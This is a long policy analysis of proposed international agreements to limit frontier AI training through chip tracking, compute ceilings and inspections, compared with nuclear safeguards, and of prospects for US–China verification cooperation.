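Chips for Peace, a similar plan from the think tank LawAI, covers the suppliers' obligations in more detail. Members would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would use controls on hardware and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them.

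### A treaty to stop large training runs

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want to stop the most advanced AI development altogether. They think that superintelligence (in the usual sense, not that of the US export rules) could well cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards it until it was safe, possibly for decades. The main rules are:

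- No training run may use more than 10^24 FLOP. Further training of a model that already exists may not use more than 10^23.
- A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.
- Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
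- Members presume denial for chip sales to non-members. They may sell chipmaking equipment to one another only if the treaty's governing council agrees unanimously.
- Members restrict research that would make training much more efficient, let developers train across unmonitored sites, or produce better AI chips.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is very low. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times as much to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale.

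The United States and China would be the first members of the council, and other powers could join. A technical body would keep the register of chips and coordinate inspections. It would have to share everything it learned with both governments, which would also run their own verification.

The council's voting rule weakens challenge inspections, one of the treaty's most important checks. A party that suspects a secret site can request an inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. Each country can face up to 20 a year. But the council must approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, and the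 other side would still have its satellites and spies, but it is odd to let the two parties with the most chips keep inspectors out.

### A pause button and two plans for verification

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could use to stop all training above a chosen threshold. The proposal combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their users, and legal controls on production and sales.

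An international agreement that rests on control of chips has been compared to income tax. The tax code sets the rates, employers withhold tax before they pay wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Similarly, a treaty would set a limit, chips would block anything above it, and inspectors would look for anyone who had evaded it. The weak point is the chips, because nobody has yet built any that can reliably enforce such a limit.

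Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider how to lower the threshold as training methods improve. An expert panel could track how much compute models need to reach a given score on a broad set of tests. If a new model matched an older one with a third of the compute, the panel could cut the threshold by two-thirds. This would keep the rule up to date, but after each cut inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters.

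Two other works focus on verification and set no ceiling. *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. Scher and Thiergart consider how to locate chips, how to show that known chips are not doing a large training run, and how to confirm that the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses.

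Scher and Thiergart would locate chips mainly by tracking them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, since a cheat might spread a forbidden computing run over many small sites. They add that export controls can make this easier, because an agreement needs the cooperation of fewer governments if the controls keep most chips in a few countries. Controls meant to deny chips to a rival could therefore help a later agreement in at least this way, provided that the rival had not built a large supply of its own in the meantime.

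### How far apart the thresholds are

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Two of those four have already been described, and the others are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table converts their limits on cluster speed into H100s, counting each H100 as 10^15 operations per second.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training needs approval or monitoring above | Clusters banned above | Clusters need approval or monitoring above |
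|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an example of the figures in circulation, so it is less of a commitment than the other figures.

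The proposals are closer than the 1,000-fold difference between their training bans suggests. Under *A Narrow Path*, the limit on clusters restricts training more than the ban does, because 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the efficiency assumed earlier. An operator would also need a licence for anything above 100 H100s. Finding every unlicensed cluster would therefore be nearly as hard for inspectors as under the draft treaty, despite the far looser training ban.

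### Why hidden chips become the hardest problem

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the threshold falls, finding hidden capacity becomes impossible before the inspectors' other two tasks do: watching known sites and bringing new chips under monitoring.

Inspectors can check a monitored site in much the same way if the threshold for a violation is lowered, because they already know where the chips are and can have the power cut if every other check fails. New chips would still come from the same few factories if a violation took 100 chips rather than 100,000, though 100 would be easier to steal in transit. A secret chip factory might become possible if dangerous AI needed only simple chips, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

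This reasoning assumes that governments admit the inspectors and obey an order to switch off. Koopmanschap and Barten say they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so their ranking covers only technical difficulty. A government might well refuse to open its known data centres to inspectors long before the threshold fell far enough for hidden ones to matter.

A hidden site is different because inspectors have to notice it from outside, and small data centres look like ordinary buildings:

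| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Three percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building this small stands out. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

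Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. In a set of satellite images, a program by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on this one study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The program's usefulness for searching a whole country would also depend on how many ordinary buildings it flagged by mistake.

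Electricity records are of limited use for finding hidden data centres. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use a lot of power around the clock. Inspectors can see the records only if the electricity company cooperates, and a government that is hiding data centres could prevent that.

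Smaller projects also employ fewer people who might report them. Suppose each person who knows of a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 300 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With ten people, it is just under 10%.

#### What public research has found

Epoch AI has located sites that hold about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 15%. The project looked only for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. Sales and company records link 15.7 million of the chips to an owner, but not always to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

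They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster. The actual number is probably lower, because the owners of the stray chips are unlikely to have put them all in one place.

These estimates assume that no operator is trying to hide a site. An operator could try to hide one by generating electricity there, so that no power lines lead to the building, or by installing the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues therefore propose sending inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

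### How many hidden chips would matter

Suppose inspectors have failed to account for one million H100-equivalents. How serious this is depends on the ceiling:

| | Ceiling of 10^27 FLOP | Ceiling of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | 290,000 | 290 |
| Share of the world's 20.2 million | 1 in 70 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Power needed | 290 MW | 0.3 MW |
| Runs that the missing million could do at once | 3 | About 3,400 |

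With the higher ceiling, inspectors could lose track of 200,000 chips and still be sure that nobody was using them to break the rule within 100 days, while 300 untracked chips would be too many with the lower ceiling.

A violator could use fewer chips by running them for longer. Over a full year, reaching the higher ceiling would take about 79,000 H100s, and reaching the lower one would take 79. But 79,000 H100s would still draw about 79 MW, which is hard to conceal.

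A site with 10,000 H100s, the smallest that satellites reliably find, could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Satellites could therefore support a ban at 10^26 FLOP if nobody hid their sites, but not one at 10^25. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued and the limit were lowered to match, a limit that started at 10^27 FLOP would fall below 3.5 × 10^25 in just over three years, and satellites would no longer be enough. This could happen sooner because newer chips do more work per watt.

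However, a low ceiling also makes each missed violation less dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly because they expect models of that size to be safe with current methods. If danger began at 10^26, a cheat with 290 hidden H100s would break the treaty but would need 100 times as many to train a dangerous model in the same period. Inspectors might tolerate missing some small clusters, as long as they found the large ones. Nobody knows how large the gap is between the ceiling and the point where models become dangerous, and it shrinks as methods improve.

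#### The first weeks of a treaty

The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. Under the projected timeline in its appendix, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but would miss the deadline for the smallest, which would take until the second year.

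This could let a cluster finish a large training run before authorities register it. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, which is about 2.5 times as fast as in the examples above. At that speed, 900 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, but authorities might not register the cluster until day 100. The appendix suggests that governments start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100s before the treaty takes effect, and a lower threshold would make sense.

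### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Most of the treaty proposals borrow something from it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one by one to see which could work for AI.

#### Detectability

The largest data centres can fairly be compared to nuclear facilities because both are hard to hide. Belfield illustrates this with a picture of a 960-megawatt Amazon data-centre campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of civilian goods with nuclear uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas several steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company.

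Remote detection fails for small sites and for equipment that has moved. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after the enrichment machines are gone. Chips leave no such trace, and a chip that is switched off gives out no heat.

#### Civilian use

Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. An H100 chip is physically the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, so an inspector has to find out what it is computing, and that can expose trade secrets. AI companies have at least as much to lose as the American drug companies that, Belfield recalls, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

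Civilian demand for chips gives countries a reason to join an agreement. The NPT offers its members access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Belfield proposes offering access to chips in the same way, as do Scher and colleagues.

#### Rate of change

The IAEA could develop slowly because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall rapidly. It began work in 1957, but its standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s. The compute needed for a given AI capability, however, is falling by two-thirds every year. If an AI agency took five years to settle its procedures and this rate continued, the same capability would by then need only about 1/240 of the compute.

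Enriched uranium stays usable for decades, but a secret stock of H100s gradually breaks down and falls further behind the best chips. This ageing helps an agreement on chips only if dangerous models keep needing better hardware.

A country that withdraws from a chip treaty could also act much faster than one that had to build a nuclear weapon. By the draft treaty's figures, a monitored site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours after inspectors left, and 10^27 in about four months. Scher and colleagues considered proposing that the world's AI chips be destroyed, which could force a country that cheated to spend a decade or more rebuilding an industry. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

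#### Inspection rights

The NPT is a poor precedent for inspecting great powers. It requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises choose which civilian sites to open. An AI treaty would have to begin with the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers.

American and Soviet arms control is a closer precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of missile factories, where they could weigh departing trucks and sometimes x-ray them. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. These agreements show that rivals can accept foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. But the inspectors were counting missiles, which is much simpler than working out what a general-purpose machine is doing.

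Nuclear safeguards offer a useful precedent for a chip treaty that would need to inspect TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities through an arrangement that also includes the United States.

Even where the comparison holds, the IAEA's record may not be good enough. Most experts credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their treaty would be comparable to a thermonuclear war. By that standard, a system only as successful as the IAEA would probably fail.

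### Whether an agreement could be enforced

The argument that an agreement could be enforced depends on dangerous AI continuing to need very large numbers of specialised chips. If it does, a violator would need hardware that only a few factories make, a building with a conspicuous power supply and hundreds of staff, so inspectors would have several independent chances to detect the violation. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even if they had to do so very soon, given strong political will and access to one another's data centres. A commentary in Lawfare calls verification possible but "not trivial".

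Scher and colleagues propose to make that premise true by banning research that would reduce the need for chips. By their count, the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview a large share of them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers might find a method that needs fewer chips. Such a project would leave far less evidence than a data centre.

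Existing AI systems make a research ban even harder to enforce. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that monitoring training was enough, because it was not obvious that these systems could do much to advance superintelligence. Models have become much better at AI research since then. A company might now use a permitted model in a declared data centre to do the forbidden research, so inspectors would have to check what the model was working on as well as whether the chips were being used for training. Scher and colleagues warned that such monitoring could become difficult or even impossible if capabilities kept advancing.

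The opposing case depends on the premise that the compute needed for dangerous AI will keep falling whatever governments do. Inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. In that case, an agreement could still delay dangerous AI, but its parties would need to use the delay to make AI safer, because the ban would not last.

There is also a political objection: even if inspectors find everything, somebody has to act on what they find. Koopmanschap and Barten leave enforcement out of their analysis, while the draft treaty allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Those threats might work against a small country, but they are much less believable against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons and either could block the council from acting. The main restraint on each would be knowing that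 if it started training again, the other would too.

A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP looks enforceable for a few years if the major powers want it, because a violation would need a site that is very hard to hide. An indefinite ban at 10^24 FLOP would require a nearly complete count of the world's chips and effective control of research. But the easier ban permits training runs larger than any known today, and nobody can say in advance whether those would be safe.

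## Whether the United States and China could share a verification system

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would need evidence about chips that both governments believed, and neither has a system for producing it. The United States is developing ways to check where its exported chips are, and some researchers hope these will grow into a system that both countries can use. That hope has three premises:

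1. Tools that work in export enforcement can later help to check an agreement.
2. The United States can offer China better chips in return for accepting checks.
3. Both countries can come to trust the same devices.

The opposing argument is that export controls lead China to distrust American chips and build more of its own. The United States would then have fewer chips in China to monitor and less to offer in a negotiation.

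### Using export tools to check an agreement

Avellar writes that methods for verifying chip exports could also help monitor future international agreements. Some of the experience would certainly carry over. A few years of location checks would show how often honest sites fail them, how much it costs to follow up, and which tricks smugglers try, all of which treaty inspectors would need to know.

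The United States and China might not trust the results of a shared system. To confirm that 29,000 H100s were still in a declared data centre in Texas, China could place a server beside the building and time the chips' signed replies. But the American government could fake those replies if the chip maker had given it copies of the chips' keys. This risk barely matters when BIS checks chips in Malaysia, because the American government has no reason to fake replies to its own agency. The United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips in China.

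In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that a country can enforce its own export controls with hardware that other countries do not trust. BIS could therefore use a device successfully for ten years without learning whether China would accept it.

Export enforcement also leaves out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States. The Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the country. A treaty would have to cover those chips first, so American companies would have to answer to Chinese or international inspectors, which export rules have not prepared them to do. Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote one of the most detailed analyses of enforcing an AI agreement, do not consider how each country would confirm that the other was enforcing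 it at home.

### Chinese objections to tracked chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and submit documents. The regulator's notice cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature. The notice gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

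Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The next day People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said that Nvidia would have to provide convincing proof of security to win back Chinese users. Such proof is very hard to provide because even thorough testing by outsiders can miss a hidden function that responds only to a signal they do not know.

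China then tightened its policy on buying Nvidia chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. When the United States began to allow H200 sales in 2026, China approved only some imports.

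It is hard to tell how much of this was about security. China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the American controls, and a security warning is a convenient way to steer buyers towards Huawei. The Financial Times also reported that Chinese officials were offended when the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips, so they don't seem worried about the chips' security.

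Still, the proposals the regulator cited were real. Congress was considering a bill to require location checks, and American authorities were hiding tracking devices in some chip shipments. In November 2026, Nvidia decided to require many foreign cloud companies to use its location software. That will probably make its denials less convincing in Beijing, even though the software cannot switch off a chip.

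China's embassy in Washington responded in July 2026 to the plan to add the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts to the defence bill. Chow reports that its spokesperson, Liu Chang, said China rejected "negative content about China" in the bill and told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". In the passages Chow quotes, Liu objects to the three bills together and does not single out location checks. China may therefore care more about losing access to chips and machines than about anyone knowing where the chips are.

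Chinese commentators widely agree that more American curbs will only push Chinese companies further towards self-sufficiency, which they see as a benefit, according to a July 2026 report by Asia Times. People who want to discourage the curbs have a reason to say this. But the rule on state-funded data centres does reduce demand for foreign chips, and it came within months of the dispute over tracking.

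There is good evidence that American proposals to track chips gave China a reason, or at least an excuse, to treat Nvidia's chips as a security risk. The evidence that these proposals caused China to build its own chips is much weaker, since China already wanted to do that and the limits on sales gave it a stronger reason.

### Offering chips in return for checks

China's chip output is so small compared with Nvidia's that access to American chips ought to be worth a lot to it. Belfield's plan for an international AI agency relies on that kind of incentive, though the plan is aimed mostly at countries that cannot make advanced chips.

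The January 2026 terms for the H200 were a rough, unintended test of shared verification. China could buy much better chips than the H20 if, among other things, the buyers screened their own customers and the exporter listed remote users in China. By November, only a small fraction of the H200s the policy was expected to allow had reached mainland China.

This suggests that the Chinese government will turn down chips that Chinese companies want, so the chips are a weaker incentive than the difference in production implies. It doesn't prove that Chinese companies would refuse checks, because the American government was taking a quarter of the revenue and the Chinese government wanted some buyers to order Chinese chips as well.

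China would also have to believe that the offer would last. American policy on the H20 changed quickly in 2025, so China would probably keep building chip factories as insurance, even after signing a deal. The more it built, the less the American offer would be worth. The combined defence bill would make it even harder for the United States to make an offer, because it would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

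In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) would rely more on threats. Salib argues that China will not agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to severely restrict trade to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but China could respond by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

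Salib's point about second place also exposes a conflict in the original argument. American export controls exist largely to keep China behind, but any offer good enough to win China's consent would probably let it catch up in computing power. The United States would have to decide that a verified limit on both countries was worth more than its lead.

### What would make a device trustworthy to rivals

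People's Daily wanted proof that Nvidia's chips were safe. Aarne and Petrie consider how rival governments could get similar proof for a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a sealed device that would monitor or limit an AI chip. They expect an international body would start with a makeshift standard based on existing technology and replace it later, as governments became more worried about attacks.

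Adapting an existing security processor would be the quickest way to begin. But chipmakers design these products for commercial customers, who face weaker attackers than a treaty's verification system would. Companies also rush to release new chips, and most buyers cannot judge how secure those chips are. A government might also struggle to make other manufacturers copy the security features, because they are often closely tied to the rest of one company's chip.

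Open specifications would reduce suspicion but not eliminate it. Projects such as OpenTitan publish designs for security hardware that anyone can examine, and governments could pay for much more thorough reviews. But many cryptographers believe that the US National Security Agency planted a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published method for generating random numbers. A government could reasonably worry about something similar in a device that it had only reviewed.

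#### Designing it together, or twice

If engineers from both countries designed the device together from scratch, each side could demand a reason for every choice, so anyone who wanted to add a hidden weakness would have to justify it to the other side. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because engineers cannot check physical protection with mathematical proofs as they sometimes can with software.

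Countries that could not work together so closely might use two security processors, one made by each side to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had the same one. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps two nested enclosures, one made by each country.

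Two processors would cost more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the overhead might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which would be tolerable. A more serious drawback is that the design protects less well against sabotage than against false reports. Either country could build a secret trigger into its own processor that would make it give a wrong answer and lock the other side's chips.

The two countries could also swap enclosures, with the United States making the ones that seal Chinese chips and China making the ones that seal American chips. Each would then have a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not do this with the security processor itself, because its maker could build in a flaw and use it to restrict the other side's chips.

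#### Inspecting samples from the factory

A trusted design is worth little if the factory can secretly build something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that:

- representatives of each side watch the factory, with cameras as well as people on site
- someone other than the manufacturer tests every security processor
- chance decides which testing centre checks a chip and which customer gets the finished device
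- inspectors examine a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, and compare detailed images of the chip with the approved design.

If n devices have been altered and inspectors recognise every altered one they examine:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.999^n

| Altered devices | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,300 | 90% |
| 29,000 | Almost 100% |

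A secret training run needs thousands of chips, so even this small sample would very probably expose it. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might take only one altered device, which the sample would miss 999 times out of 1,000.

A larger sample would soon become expensive. In a production run of a million devices, examining one in 1,000 would cost about $34 million if testing destroyed the devices and each was worth as much as an H100 at release. Inspectors would have to examine about 23,000 devices, at a cost of nearly $800 million, to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered ones.

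The checks would have to continue after the chips were installed. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors visit chips chosen at random from a register. Each device could log when it was switched off, and its owner would have to explain any long gap. Owners could send broken devices to a trusted site for destruction. Aarne and Petrie also expect each country's intelligence services to look for cheating.

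A country with its own chip industry could still make AI chips without the device, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If China relied on Huawei's chips, the system would work only if China fitted the device to them and let inspectors into the factories. American control over Nvidia's sales could not force China to do either, so China would have to want the agreement.

#### Monitors outside the chip

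Equipment outside the chip avoids some of these problems. The system for fingerprinting a cluster's data traffic, for example, would not depend on who made the chips. A network tap or power meter is also much simpler than an AI chip, so each country could build its own from a shared design and compare the readings.

*Verification for International AI Governance* finds that many kinds of agreement look verifiable, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. If monitoring devices outside the chips worked well enough, it would matter much less whether the two countries bought their chips from the same company. China's move towards its own chips would then weaken America's bargaining position but not make verification impossible. The host country would still have to admit inspectors to install the monitors and check the seals, and the monitors would not reveal a hidden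 site.

A shared system seems more likely to start with simple outside monitors that both countries helped design than with American location software. Export enforcement could provide useful experience, but it probably isn't the best way to build trust.

### Research by both sides

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. The paper presents verification as a way for countries to pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that others are keeping theirs. This differs greatly from American export enforcement, in which one country writes the rules and checks whether others follow them.

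Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to consider what the two countries could verify together and where the limits are. They then examine how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. A promise to develop AI safely is too vague to check, but a claim that a named data centre did no training run above 10^26 FLOP in June is specific enough, although checking it would still be difficult.

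They discuss three approaches, which they regard as complementary:

- oversight-based verification
- proof-based verification
- infrastructure-based verification.

In the ordinary sense, "oversight" would cover inspections and audits, "proof" would cover cryptographic evidence about a computation, and "infrastructure" would cover monitoring of chips or data centres. Combining the three makes sense because, for example, even a perfect cryptographic record of one cluster would not show whether a second, undeclared cluster exists.

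Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical ones acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies. They also consider how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. The immediate aim is dialogue and mutual learning, to prepare for more capable AI systems that might need more ambitious rules. It is encouraging that researchers from both countries could agree on this much, but they cannot commit their governments.

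Other Chinese work also suggests that objections to American tracking need not extend to verification in general. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also proposes that AI systems keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that the developer not be the only one holding them. These proposals are for checks on AI developers, however, and a check by a rival government would be much harder to accept.

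*China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao 2022) reviews China's record on arms control, which gives some reason for both hope and doubt. China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has received its inspectors for decades, but it has never accepted a verified limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. An AI treaty would be closer to a nuclear limit than to the chemical weapons ban if China saw computing power as vital to its military strength.

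#### A joint experiment

Rivals can test verification methods together before they agree on what to limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival chances to do harm, and finds that verification research may be a suitable area. The paper cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own instruments to measure nuclear explosions at both countries' test sites. The two governments had disagreed for years about how to measure the size of an underground test. In 1990 they agreed on checks for a treaty they had signed in 1974.

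An AI version could be much cheaper. Each country could bring a small cluster of its own chips to a neutral site and train an openly available model while trying to disguise the training, which the other country would try to detect with a power meter. Neither would have to reveal a valuable model, and both would learn how often the detector failed on real hardware. The test would also help answer the Chinese demand for proof, since Chinese engineers could take the equipment apart.

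The scientists in the nuclear experiment knew exactly what they had to measure because the two countries had already signed a treaty with an agreed limit. An AI experiment would lack that advantage.

### What the two governments have agreed

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would start official talks on AI. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the talks promised to end a two-year freeze. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the meeting's most important achievements. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that only Beijing announced them as a formal outcome of the summit.

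Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. President Xi then visited Washington, and the White House published the American account of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

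According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two countries agreed to:

- hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November
- set up a communication channel for AI incidents
- use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

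Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This went further than an understanding of November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how the new agreement would work. Both reports rely on the American government's account of the talks.

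There is no public sign that the two governments agreed on anything about chips or verification. Berkowitz's account of the September fact sheet mentions neither. The summit covered many other subjects, including North Korea, Iran's nuclear programme and tolls on international waterways, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The November understanding would also be almost impossible to check with chip-monitoring tools, because they cannot detect whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's suggestion.

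The United States has kept its chip controls separate from its AI talks with China. It restricted remote access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The Treasury Department had helped write that rule while its secretary was leading the talks, so the department was well placed to link the two, for example by offering to relax part of the rule in return for joint tests of monitoring equipment. It gave no public sign of doing so.

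The dialogue could still take up verification. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use it to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers binding agreements with real force probably impossible for now and calls instead for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves safety on its own. This less ambitious approach fits what the governments have done so far, and it could include developing compatible monitoring equipment.

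Export controls may hinder even technical talks. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics expect Beijing to use the dialogue to object to the controls. China could fairly object if the United States asked it to accept location checks on imported chips while exempting chips on American soil. An offer to test the same equipment in both countries would be easier to defend.

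People have compared the new incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline opened in 1963, but the superpowers did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. AI is developing much too quickly to wait 24 years, so the United States and China would have to start testing verification long before they trusted each other.
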